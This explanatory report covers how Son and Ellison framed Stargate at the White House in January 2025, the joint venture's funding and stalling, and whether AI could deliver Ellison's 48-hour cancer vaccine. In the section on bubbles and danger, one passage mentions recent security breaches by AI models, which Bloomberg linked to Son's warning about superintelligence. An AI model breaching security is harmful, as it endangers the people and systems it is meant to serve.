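# How Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison presented the purpose of Stargate

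## What did Son and Ellison say at the White House in January 2025?

Stargate is a joint venture to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, the first full day of his second term. He appeared with Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor; Larry Ellison of Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company; and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The partners aimed to invest $500 billion within four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. In explaining the project's purpose, Son looked ahead to artificial superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond any person's, while Ellison talked about medicine, including a cancer vaccine that robots could make for a single patient in about 48 hours.

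OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a written statement from the same day, listed four founding investors: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. All four investors were to put in equity, meaning owners' money. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported two days later that some of the first $100 billion would probably be debt, and that SoftBank was responsible for raising it. Axios also noted that Stargate made OpenAI less reliant on the infrastructure of Microsoft, its largest investor.

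In January 2025, the speakers used "Stargate" to mean the joint venture. OpenAI has since used the name more loosely. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes Stargate as the company's own long-term effort to secure computing capacity. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture and now used "Stargate" as an umbrella term.

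### What the two men's companies stood to gain

Son founded SoftBank in 1981 as a software wholesaler, and it later moved into broadband, mobile phones and then technology investing. It controls the chip designer Arm, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that Arm would provide chip technology for Stargate. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) reported that the company had invested $2.2 billion in OpenAI since September 2024 and had agreed to invest up to $40 billion more, of which it planned to pass $10 billion to co-investors. By November 2026 it had invested $64.6 billion for roughly 13 per cent of OpenAI, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* So Son was to arrange the money for OpenAI's buildings while his company's stake in OpenAI grew.

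Ellison co-founded Oracle and was its executive chairman and chief technology officer. Oracle rents out computing power, and since buying the health-records company Cerner in 2022 it has also sold hospitals the software that stores their patients' records. He spoke about both businesses. According to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, and the first two supply capacity to Oracle's cloud, which runs OpenAI's work there. Oracle was part of the plans for Abilene before the partners announced the joint venture. DatacenterDynamics reported that under the original plan, Oracle would lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use.

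### AGI, superintelligence and what the buildings do

An AI data centre houses specialised chips, with the electricity and cooling to keep them running. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model each time somebody uses it. Crusoe designed the Abilene campus for both (Crusoe, 2025). The same hardware can work on tumour genetics or advertising copy.

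One reason to expect more data centers to produce smarter AI is that they add usable computing. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, split the growth of usable computing into three yearly factors. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much hardware each year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms do the same work with about a third of the computing. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold rise every year. Stargate contributes to the investment factor. If investment stayed flat, usable computing would still grow about 4.5 times a year. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a tenfold rise would improve AI's abilities, which might grow in proportion to computing or far more slowly.

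Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Stargate's two lead partners, OpenAI and SoftBank, define it somewhat differently. OpenAI's Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. SoftBank Group's *Toward the ASI Era*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, defines it as intelligence equivalent to a human's. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give people, but still describes the term as nebulous. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a fuzzy thing, sidestepped a question about whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Siegler concludes that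 AGI has become a marketing term. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to judge whether a forecast that AGI is close is right or wrong.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and Son defines it as a machine 10,000 times smarter than a person. In its 2025 report, SoftBank says it expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years and ASI within ten.

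### The order of the remarks

News reports reworded some of what the men said, so the official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), is the better guide. (It has a slip of its own. The official note puts the event in the East Room, and the editors of the American Presidency Project, an online archive, point out that the video plainly shows the Roosevelt Room.)

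Trump spoke first, at 5:19 p.m. He presented Stargate as a new American company, emphasized jobs and competition with China, and promised emergency declarations to help it get electricity. Then he called on Ellison.

After thanking Trump, Ellison said the first data centres were already under construction in Texas. He described ten buildings of half a million square feet each, to be followed by ten more and by other sites beyond Abilene. The developer, Crusoe, reported buildings of about that size, but fewer of them. It began work on two, totalling 980,000 square feet, in June 2024, and announced in March 2025 that it had started on six more. Unless Ellison was counting planned buildings or buildings elsewhere, only two were under way when he spoke. Work on those two had begun seven months before Trump announced the venture.

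Ellison then gave electronic health records as an example of what the computing was for, calling them "maybe the most charismatic" of the applications Oracle was building. He said AI would go through a patient's records, help the doctor understand the patient's condition, and support a better plan of care. A doctor on an Indian reservation could see how a doctor at Stanford or at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre, would treat the same patient. He began this description in the conditional but ended it in the present tense, saying "We actually provide all of that information, all of that guidance". A listener could not have told whether hospitals already had the tool or Oracle was still working on it.

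This is a fairly practical use of AI. It requires a capable model and enough chips to run it for many hospitals. Ellison did not say why it required $500 billion of buildings, and he may not have meant that it did, since he offered it only "to give you an idea".

Son spoke next. He joked about his rising pledges to Trump, repeated the $100 billion start and the $500 billion goal, and named the partners. "This is not just for business," he said, adding, "As Larry said, this will help people's life." He then went much further. "I think AGI is coming very, very soon," he said, and began to describe what would follow, but interrupted himself to add "that's not the goal". After AGI, he said, "artificial superintelligence will come to solve the issues" that mankind had never imagined it could solve.

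Son said that AGI was not the goal and that superintelligence would come next. He did not say outright that superintelligence was the goal. The natural reading is that it was, with AGI a step towards it, and SoftBank's later documents support this. He did not name a problem that superintelligence would solve, say when it would arrive, or explain how a data centre would lead from AGI to superintelligence.

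The press also tidied his English in this passage. *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (Gerut, 2025) put the sentence about superintelligence in quotation marks but reworded its ending, without changing the meaning. It also left Oracle out of the equity funders, so the early reports need some care on the founding facts too.

Altman said he thought Stargate would be "the most important project of this era". He was glad of the chance, "as Masa said, for AGI to get built here", along with hundreds of thousands of jobs and a new industry. But Son had not said where AGI would be built, and he had just said that AGI was not the goal. Altman presented AGI as the goal and did not mention superintelligence.

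Nobody had mentioned a vaccine when Trump asked Altman to "just say one word" about medical research and cancer. Altman first deferred to Son and Ellison ("These guys can maybe share more"), then predicted that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate". Ellison then asked to step in. He described a blood test that would catch cancer early, followed by an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for the patient's own cells to follow. The vaccine would be designed for the individual patient from the genetic sequence of the tumour, and he said robots could make it, using AI, "in about 48 hours". He introduced it as one of the most exciting things "we're working on" and ended by calling it "the promise of AI".

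How far the vaccine counts as a purpose of Stargate depends partly on the order of these remarks. Ellison used his opening to talk about buildings and health records, and brought up the vaccine later, while answering a question Trump had asked someone else. The remark was hardly offhand, since he had mentioned cancer patients in his opening and had the details ready. But he said only that AI would make the vaccine possible, and never claimed that the partners had founded Stargate to make vaccines.

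No reporter questioned these claims. Reporters asked about pardons, tariffs, Ukraine and TikTok, and their one question about data centres concerned federal land. Nobody asked Son when superintelligence would arrive, or Ellison who was making the vaccine and whether any patient had received one.

### The purposes in writing

OpenAI and SoftBank gave other reasons in the statement they published that day. They wrote that the new infrastructure would secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of American jobs and benefit the world economy. They also said it would help to re-industrialise the United States and provide a strategic capability for the national security of the country and its allies. They closed by saying they looked forward to developing AGI for the benefit of all humanity. They did not mention superintelligence or medicine.

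SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) has the same text as OpenAI's announcement and appears under both companies' names. On the day Son said at the White House that AGI was not the goal, SoftBank published a statement that named no goal beyond AGI. The two do not necessarily contradict each other, since companies writing jointly tend to settle on what both will sign, and AGI was already OpenAI's stated mission. But people who read only the announcement would not have learned that Stargate's chairman was aiming at superintelligence.

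In the written version, OpenAI and SoftBank also stated that the infrastructure was for OpenAI, which wanted more computing to train models and deliver products. None of the four men at the lectern mentioned this. The buildings would therefore contribute only indirectly to the medical advances Ellison described. OpenAI would train models in them, and then Oracle or someone else would use those models to make medical tools. Ellison partly acknowledged this when he credited the tools that "Sam and Masa are providing". The vaccine would also need laboratories and clinical trials. Son's goal would instead require larger and larger training runs to reach AGI, and then a kind of system that nobody has built.

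The same data centers could in principle serve all these purposes, but a chip being used to train the next model can't be used to analyze health records at the same time, and OpenAI would decide how to divide the computing time. Building the data centers would provide construction jobs and computing capacity in the United States largely regardless of what the models can do, while the cures and superintelligence depend entirely on the models' abilities.

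SoftBank Group put Son's version in writing ten weeks later, when it announced its further investment in OpenAI. It described AGI as a milestone on the path to ASI and said it was pursuing Stargate because massive computing power is essential for reaching both.

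## What did Son want superintelligence for, and did the money he pledged arrive?

Son called superintelligence his life's purpose months before he appeared at the White House. "I think I was born to realize ASI," he told SoftBank's shareholders in June 2024. *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Son also described his earlier investments, from Uber to Alibaba, as a "warm-up". The speech followed heavy losses at SoftBank's Vision Fund, its main means of investing in technology companies, which lost $27 billion in one financial year and $32 billion in the next before returning to profit. Son told the shareholders that he had cried in 2022 over having achieved so little.

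Son predicted that AGI would be about ten times smarter than people and arrive in three to five years, and that ASI would be 10,000 times smarter and arrive within ten, according to CoinGeek, which added that most experts expected AGI to take much longer. His forecast for superintelligence has tended to stay about ten years away as time passes. He was already predicting it within a decade in October 2023, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, and SoftBank's 2025 annual report still put ASI up to ten years off. In June 2026 he suggested it might come sooner. He told CNBC that AI would build OpenAI's next model because human engineers would no longer be smart enough, according to Farhath (2026) in *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner*.

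Son's phrase "10,000 times smarter" would be hard to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so a score of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100. Son could mean a machine that does what people do, only much faster, or one that solves problems no number of people could solve. He could also mean computing power. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, usable computing power would increase 10,000-fold in four years.

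The baseline Son uses also varies. In Daniel's account, he compares ASI with the most intelligent person on the planet, while in AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) he compares it with "a human". In 2024 Son put AGI at ten times human intelligence, but SoftBank's report a year later put it at equal to human intelligence. Anyone checking the forecast in 2035 would first have to choose a test.

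### Happiness for everyone and a quadrillion yen

Son gave his fullest account of what superintelligence is for in *CEO Message* (Son, 2026), a letter to investors dated 24 June 2026. He describes it as a tool and a partner that would tutor students, guide patients through treatment and, once built into robots, take over dangerous jobs. He writes that the aim is happiness for everyone, and recalls his father telling him, "Do not live your life for money." That February, he had told TIME that access to superintelligence was "almost like a human right" and that any village without it in 30 years would be "dramatically left out", as Sen (2026) reported in *Masayoshi Son Says AI Access Should Be 'Human Right'*.

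In the same letter, Son says he wants SoftBank's net asset value, the worth of its holdings minus its debts, to grow from ¥74 trillion in June 2026 to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042, about $6.2 trillion at the exchange rate he used. That would take growth of nearly 18 per cent a year for 16 years, which is slower than the growth he reports for the previous 16. He wants SoftBank to get there as the "No. 1 Platform Provider" for ASI, with leading positions in AI models through OpenAI, in chips through Arm, and in data centres and robots.

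According to Tomás in *SoftBank aims to lead artificial super intelligence era*, Son told shareholders in June 2025 that coming first mattered because he expected superintelligence to be a winner-takes-all business, as personal-computer software had been for Microsoft and online search for Google. He wanted SoftBank to be "the organizer of the industry".

AI could benefit humanity without benefiting SoftBank. A cure is worth the same to a patient whichever company supplied the AI, but SoftBank profits only if it owns a good part of the supply. The two benefits may even conflict, because a company that takes the whole market can charge what it likes, and high prices would be hard to reconcile with access as something close to a human right. Son could point out that Google dominates search and charges searchers nothing, but he doesn't explain in the letter who would pay for the village.

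### Bubbles, rounding errors and danger

Critics mostly doubt that AI will earn enough to pay for the buildings. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) compared OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments for energy and computing with the $20 billion of revenue the company expected that year. The bank HSBC calculated that OpenAI would need to find another $207 billion even if it were making more than $200 billion by 2030.

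Son told the June 2026 shareholder meeting that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI". He gives a better argument in his letter, where he says that people once doubted the internet too, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft went on to reshape whole industries. This is true, but many early internet investors still lost their money in the dot-com crash, which Son lived through. AI data centres could likewise cost more than they earn, even if AI is as important as he thinks.

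In July 2026 Son said that the world would need to invest almost $5 trillion a year in AI infrastructure, and that AI-related industries would account for about 20 per cent of world GDP by 2040, as Ono (2026) reported in *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*. Stargate's $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year, so Son was describing almost forty times that annual spending.

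Son didn't explain how he had arrived at the $5 trillion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. He said it would be "a rounding error" if AI revenue reached a fifth of world GDP, but Stanciuc objects that this justification is a ratio, not a calculation. In October Son put that fifth at $46 trillion, as 卜 reported in Chinese in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*. By Son's own figures, the spending would take about 11 per cent of the revenue. An industry could afford that, but it's much more than a rounding error, and the investors have to pay before the revenue exists.

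Son's tone changed at an event in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, where he said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". He added that countries would have to build trust to control the threat, according to *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin notes that Bloomberg found the remark uncharacteristic and linked it to recent security breaches by AI models.

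Son still wants developers to speed up, according to nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), a summary of a video interview published nine days later. He argues that technology will supply the remedies, including "good" AI agents, alongside rules like those for driving. The two positions are consistent if the danger lies in who holds the technology, because responsible developers would then want to get there first, but less so if the machine itself might misbehave. In his letter, Son calls for a superintelligence "guided by wisdom" and in harmony with human morality, but he doesn't explain how anyone would build one.

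### How $100 billion became $500 billion

Son first pledged to invest $50 billion in the United States after Trump's 2016 election victory. On 16 December 2024, at Trump's club in Florida, he doubled that to $100 billion over four years, with a plan for 100,000 jobs, according to Fortune's *‘GET READY TO ROCK’* (2024). Hoffman's *SoftBank CEO pledges $100 billion, more jobs for Trump’s America* (2024) quoted his explanation: "President Trump is a double-down president." Trump asked him on the spot to make it $200 billion, and Son laughed and called him a "great negotiator", according to Bloomberg's *The ‘Science Fiction’ Behind Trump’s $1.6 Trillion Pledge Parade* (2025). Five weeks later, the figure had risen to $500 billion.

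The $100 billion, though, was what SoftBank planned to invest, while the $500 billion was a goal for four partners, their lenders and investors who had yet to join. Axios reported that Stargate formed part of Son's December promise. Son's pledge was now part of a much larger goal that others would mostly pay for, so he hadn't raised it fivefold.

How much would the founders themselves put in? Altman told colleagues the day after the announcement that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, and that OpenAI would hold about 40 per cent of the venture, according to The Information. It put Oracle and MGX at $7 billion each. Together that makes $52 billion, roughly half of the $100 billion that the partners had promised to start spending immediately and about a tenth of the $500 billion. The other $448 billion would have to come from debt and new investors, at nearly nine dollars for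 every dollar from the founders. (The reported figures don't quite fit together. If $19 billion bought 40 per cent, the total would be $47.5 billion, so they are probably approximate.)

Elon Musk attacked the plan almost at once. "They don't actually have the money," he said, as quoted in Wccftech's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim*. Altman denied it, and Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, called the financial backing "quite solid". None of the three was neutral, because Musk runs xAI, a rival of OpenAI, Altman runs OpenAI, and SoftBank controls Arm.

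Musk had a point if his claim is taken literally. Firstpost's *Softbank to invest $100 bn in US in next 4 years* reported doubts about Son's December pledge of $100 billion because SoftBank had only about $30 billion on hand. But developers rarely hold the whole cost of a project in cash before they start. They raise it as they go, mostly from lenders, so the partners mainly had to show they could raise the money as quickly as they had promised.

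### What happened to the joint venture

On 7 August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Stargate project had not started and had raised no funds towards its $500 billion. In June Oracle's then chief executive, Safra Catz, had told investors that Stargate hadn't formed yet, according to Asianet Newsable. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the joint venture had not completed any data-centre deals and that OpenAI and SoftBank disagreed over terms. Wccftech added that the two companies had cut their plans for the year to one small data centre in Ohio.

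Yet construction under the Stargate name continued throughout. In July OpenAI announced another agreement with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) of data centre capacity. OpenAI said that this and the Abilene site brought the capacity under development to more than 5 GW, and that it expected to exceed the commitment announced at the White House. SoftBank was not a party to the Oracle deal. With that deal and a smaller one with the cloud company CoreWeave, OpenAI had arranged almost as much capacity as the partners had first pledged for Stargate, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*.

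OpenAI used the name "Stargate" for both the joint venture and sites in which SoftBank had no part, even though SoftBank held the trademark. The joint venture had stalled while OpenAI's other projects went ahead, which helps explain both the reports of failure and OpenAI's reports of progress.

On 23 September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and an unnamed Midwestern location. These brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. The companies said they were on course to secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule.

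Five months later, Gardizy (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*, reported that the joint venture had no staff. It wasn't developing any data centres, and the partners had spent months arguing over who was responsible for what, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which summarises the same reporting. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centres, but lenders wouldn't finance a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. It then went back to Oracle and SoftBank for a separate deal with each. Under these deals, as Financial News (2026) described them, the two companies would own the data centres and OpenAI would control the design. OpenAI also missed its target of securing 10 GW through the two companies by the end of 2025, and bought capacity from Amazon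 and Google, among others.

### Who borrowed the money

Oracle rents the Abilene site rather than owning it. The investment firm Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe set up a separate company for the site, which borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). Oracle's rent under a 17-year lease repays the loan. If Oracle stopped paying, JPMorgan could take the land and the data centre, but it couldn't pursue Blue Owl or Crusoe for any remaining debt. Blue Owl also borrowed $18 billion, mostly from Japanese banks, for a site in New Mexico that Oracle is leasing for OpenAI. At both sites, the lenders depend on Oracle's rent, and Oracle needs OpenAI to pay for the computing.

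The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* reports that investors bought about $14 billion of bonds paying 7.5 per cent interest to finance a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, while Related Digital and Blackstone supplied about $2 billion of equity. Equity therefore covers about an eighth of that financing, close to the tenth implied by the founders' figures in January 2025, but it came from investors other than Stargate's four founders.

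SoftBank's largest construction project under the Stargate label is a 10 GW campus in Ohio, which its company SB Energy will build and own. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on the campus in August 2026. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss (Deutscher, 2026: *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, 8 per cent of the total, in 2028, and construction is due to continue through 2032.

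Most of the money that SoftBank has demonstrably paid went into OpenAI's shares. In March 2025 it signed a commitment to invest, and it met this in full with a last payment of $22.5 billion that December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). It then agreed to invest another $30 billion in three instalments during 2026, bringing its total to $64.6 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It paid the last instalment in October. If buying shares in an American company counts as investing in America, Son has delivered over $60 billion of his December 2024 pledge in two years. But OpenAI decides how to spend that money and needn't spend it on buildings.

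SoftBank borrowed much of the money. In March 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that it planned to replace with other funding, mainly to pay for the OpenAI shares (SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). All of July's $10 billion instalment came from that loan. Constantin reports that the last $10 billion came from the largest sale on record of high-yield corporate bonds, which pay more interest because they carry more risk. Wilkins's *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion* (2026) reports that SoftBank lost $7 billion between July and September and that its shares have fallen by nearly half since June. SoftBank first attributed $3.7 billion of the loss to financing for data-centre projects in Ohio, but later said that amount was unrelated to Ohio.

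After raising $20 billion, Oracle stated on 20 November 2026 that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Under that contract, OpenAI is to buy about $300 billion of computing over five years, or some $60 billion a year, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Oracle*. Oracle's statement means that it can pay for what it has promised to supply. It doesn't establish that OpenAI can pay Oracle $60 billion a year, which is three times the revenue OpenAI expected for the whole of 2025. Oracle itself doesn't expect to take in more cash than it spends on operations and construction (positive free cash flow) until the second half of its 2028 financial year.

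### What stood by late 2026

In the same statement, Oracle described Abilene as "nearly complete" and already in use. OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model there. Oracle's next large campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Nvidia chips within weeks. Construction of a 1 GW campus developed and owned by SB Energy began in Milam County, Texas, in October 2025.

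None of these sites appears to have come through the joint venture that Son chaired. Crusoe was building at Abilene before the partners announced the venture, and the later campuses are based on leases and two-party deals. SoftBank is contributing to the construction through SB Energy. Most of the Ohio campus is due after the four years in which the partners had aimed to invest the $500 billion.

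## Could AI deliver the cancer vaccine that Ellison described?

Companies can already do some version of each step that Ellison described, from the blood test to the finished vaccine, usually with AI's help, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than others. A personal mRNA vaccine succeeded in a large melanoma trial in 2026, but the largest trial of a blood test for early cancer missed its main goal. Vaccine makers also still need weeks to produce a dose, rather than the 48 hours Ellison spoke of.

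These vaccines treat people who already have cancer, unlike a measles vaccine, which protects healthy people. In the transcript of Trump's remarks, Ellison refers to "our—the cancer vaccine", apparently correcting himself. He names no laboratory, drug maker or trial.

### Finding a cancer in the blood

Dying cells, including tumour cells, release scraps of DNA into the bloodstream. Tumour DNA carries mutations and unusual chemical marks. Software trained on blood from people with and without cancer can learn to recognise these patterns, so AI is central to this step. Galleri, a test made by the American company Grail, works this way and also predicts where in the body the signal comes from.

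Ellison said that fragments of "all of our cancers" float in the blood. Many tumours do shed DNA, but small ones shed very little. A tube of blood holds only thousands of copies of any given stretch of DNA, so if a tumour contributes one copy in 100,000, the tube will probably contain none of the tumour's copies. Better software can't find DNA that isn't in the sample. In a large validation study that Grail published in 2021, its Galleri test detected about 90 per cent of cancers at stage IV, when the cancer has spread, but only about 17 per cent at stage I, the earliest stage, when a warning would help most.

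The NHS-Galleri trial studied the test in conditions close to ordinary use. About 142,000 people in England, aged 50 to 77, gave blood once a year for three years. Researchers ran the test on samples from half of them, chosen at random, and compared the cancers that doctors later diagnosed in the two groups. The goal was a statistically significant reduction in stage III and stage IV cancers combined in the tested group. In February 2026 Grail announced that the trial had missed this goal, though it reported fewer stage IV cancers.

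Ellison also said that AI would pick out the cancers that "seriously" threaten the patient, which is harder to test. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and treating them would only hurt the patient. AI could learn to tell these from dangerous ones, but only from records of what eventually happened to patients, which take years to collect. Aggressive tumours tend to shed more DNA, so a blood test partly separates them from harmless ones, even if it wasn't designed to.

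### Choosing what the vaccine should attack

A positive blood test alone usually isn't enough to make a personal cancer vaccine. The most advanced one, Moderna and Merck's intismeran, starts from a sample of the patient's tumour, according to Steinzor (2026) in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*. Ellison's account therefore leaves out a stage after the blood test, when doctors would have to find the tumour with a scan and remove all or part of it.

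The laboratory then compares the DNA of the tumour with that of the patient's healthy cells to find the tumour's mutations. Some mutations change the tumour's proteins, and immune cells can recognise the altered pieces, called neoantigens, as foreign. A tumour may have hundreds of mutations, but its cells display only some of the altered pieces on their surface, and fewer still provoke an immune attack. The patient's own genes also affect which pieces the cells display, so two people with the same mutation may need different vaccines.

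AI can probably improve the vaccine most in the software that predicts which neoantigens are the best targets. Intismeran carries instructions for up to 34 of them, which helps compensate for poor predictions. If one target in four provoked a response, 34 would give eight or nine useful ones, and a model that doubled that rate would give about 17. Researchers would still have to find out whether patients with more useful targets stay well for longer.

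Patients have already received vaccines designed with AI. The French company Transgene makes one called TG4050, and AI from the Japanese company NEC picks the mutations it targets. It uses a modified virus instead of mRNA. In a small randomised trial in head and neck cancer, none of the 16 vaccinated patients had relapsed after two years, compared with three of the 16 who didn't get the vaccine at first. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the vaccine did nothing, all three relapses would fall in the unvaccinated group about one time in nine.

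None of this work seems to have needed Stargate. Half of the patients in intismeran's large trial had been in it for at least two years when the companies analysed the results in 2026. They must therefore have joined by October 2024, when the first buildings in Abilene were still under construction. Choosing a few dozen mutations for one patient also takes little computing power compared with what a gigawatt campus can provide. There may be an indirect link by now, because Moderna's staff use ChatGPT and OpenAI runs some of its work at Stargate sites, but that is very different from using a data centre to design vaccines.

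### What could happen in 48 hours?

Ellison's two-day figure is most plausible for the manufacturing alone. Once the design is ready, enzymes copy a DNA template into mRNA within hours. The manufacturer then purifies the mRNA and wraps it in tiny particles of fat, which help it enter the patient's cells. Machines can do much of this, and two days isn't an absurd target.

Ellison first said that robots could "make" the vaccine in about 48 hours, but then went further and asked his listeners to imagine having it "available in 48 hours". To make it available, the manufacturer would also have to check the finished dose. In the standard sterility test, a laboratory watches a sample for microbial growth for 14 days, seven times as long as Ellison allowed for the whole job. Faster tests exist, and a manufacturer could use them if it convinced regulators that they were as reliable.

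The sample also has to reach the laboratory, which needs time to sequence it and choose the targets. Moderna has said that going from tumour sample to finished vaccine takes about six weeks. In a trial of autogene cevumeran, a personalised mRNA vaccine from BioNTech and Genentech, patients with pancreatic cancer got their first dose about nine weeks after surgery.

A faster vaccine could help patients whose cancer might return while they wait. If Moderna cut its six-week wait to two days, patients could start nearly six weeks sooner. But a full course would still take about 24 weeks, based on the intismeran trial, in which patients had up to nine injections, three weeks apart.

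Even if a dose could be made in two days, researchers would still need trials to find out whether the vaccine works. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the American regulator did not authorise it until that December, after trials involving tens of thousands of people. Those trials were unusually fast because the virus was spreading widely, so researchers soon saw who fell ill. In a cancer vaccine trial, they may have to wait years to see whose tumours return.

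Researchers can't run a separate trial for each personal vaccine, so they test the method of designing and making them. If regulators approve the method, later patients would wait only for their own dose, which makes Ellison's idea more realistic.

### What the trials have found

Intismeran has by far the strongest results. In August 2026, Moderna and Merck announced that it had become the first mRNA cancer vaccine to succeed in a late-stage trial, according to Reuters' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026). Detailed figures followed in October.

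The trial had 1,137 patients with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at stages IIB to IV. Surgeons had removed all the cancer they could find, but the risk of it returning was high enough that the patients needed further treatment. Everyone received pembrolizumab, an established drug that stops tumours from switching off immune cells. Two thirds of the patients, chosen at random, also received intismeran, and the rest received a placebo. The trial therefore measured what the vaccine adds to an already effective drug.

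After two years, 82.2 per cent of the vaccinated patients were alive with no recurrence, compared with 70.0 per cent of the others, a difference of about one patient in eight. Over the whole follow-up period, Steinzor reports a 42 per cent lower risk of recurrence or death, with a plausible range of 25 to 55 per cent. The vaccine also reduced the risk of death or spread to distant parts of the body by 38 per cent.

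For the first six months, the vaccine made no visible difference. After that, the risk of recurrence or death was 58 per cent lower in the vaccinated group. The delay makes sense because patients needed about six months to complete the course. But the 58 per cent figure leaves out everyone whose cancer came back in those first six months, so the 42 per cent figure is the better guide for a patient deciding whether to start treatment.

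The vaccine added few serious side effects. About 14.2 per cent of vaccinated patients had severe reactions to their treatment, compared with 13.4 per cent of those on pembrolizumab alone. About half of the vaccinated patients had a fever, and about half had pain at the injection site. The companies report a favourable trend in survival, but too few patients have died so far to establish whether the vaccine helps people live longer.

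The evidence for autogene cevumeran is much thinner, though it concerns a deadlier disease. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering gave it to 16 patients after surgery for pancreatic cancer, along with chemotherapy and another immune drug. Eight patients had a strong immune response to the vaccine. After about three years, the cancer had returned in two of those eight and in seven of the other eight, according to a follow-up published in 2025. The difference is large, but the vaccine may not have caused it, because patients whose immune systems can respond to a vaccine may also be better at fighting cancer without one. BioNTech and Genentech have since started a randomised trial, designed for about 260 patients, which should help settle the question.

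### Investors and opponents of mRNA

Investors had hoped for more from intismeran, which had cut the risk of recurrence or death by about half in an earlier, smaller trial. Moderna's shares fell 21 per cent when the companies released the October figures. Steinzor reports that analysts at the bank RBC Capital Markets thought the results meaningful and good enough for approval, but questioned whether the vaccine was worth its price, because giving immune drugs before surgery might work about as well for less money. This is a serious objection to Ellison's picture. The production costs of a vaccine made for one person can't be spread across thousands of patients, so somebody would need to make it cheaply as well as quickly. Robots might do more to lower those costs than to get production down to 48 hours.

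Analysts at BMO Capital Markets warned against assuming that the vaccine would work in cancers other than melanoma. Melanomas tend to have many mutations, which gives vaccine designers more targets. Moderna and Merck are running nine mid-stage and late-stage trials in several types of tumour, including three late-stage trials in lung cancer. The results should show before long whether the vaccine works in other cancers.

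Opponents of mRNA vaccines objected to Ellison's remarks because they distrusted the technology itself. Some wrongly described Stargate as a vaccine programme, but the partners had founded it to build data centres for OpenAI. The common claim that mRNA vaccines rewrite a person's genes is also wrong. The mRNA doesn't enter the part of the cell that holds the DNA, and the body breaks it down.

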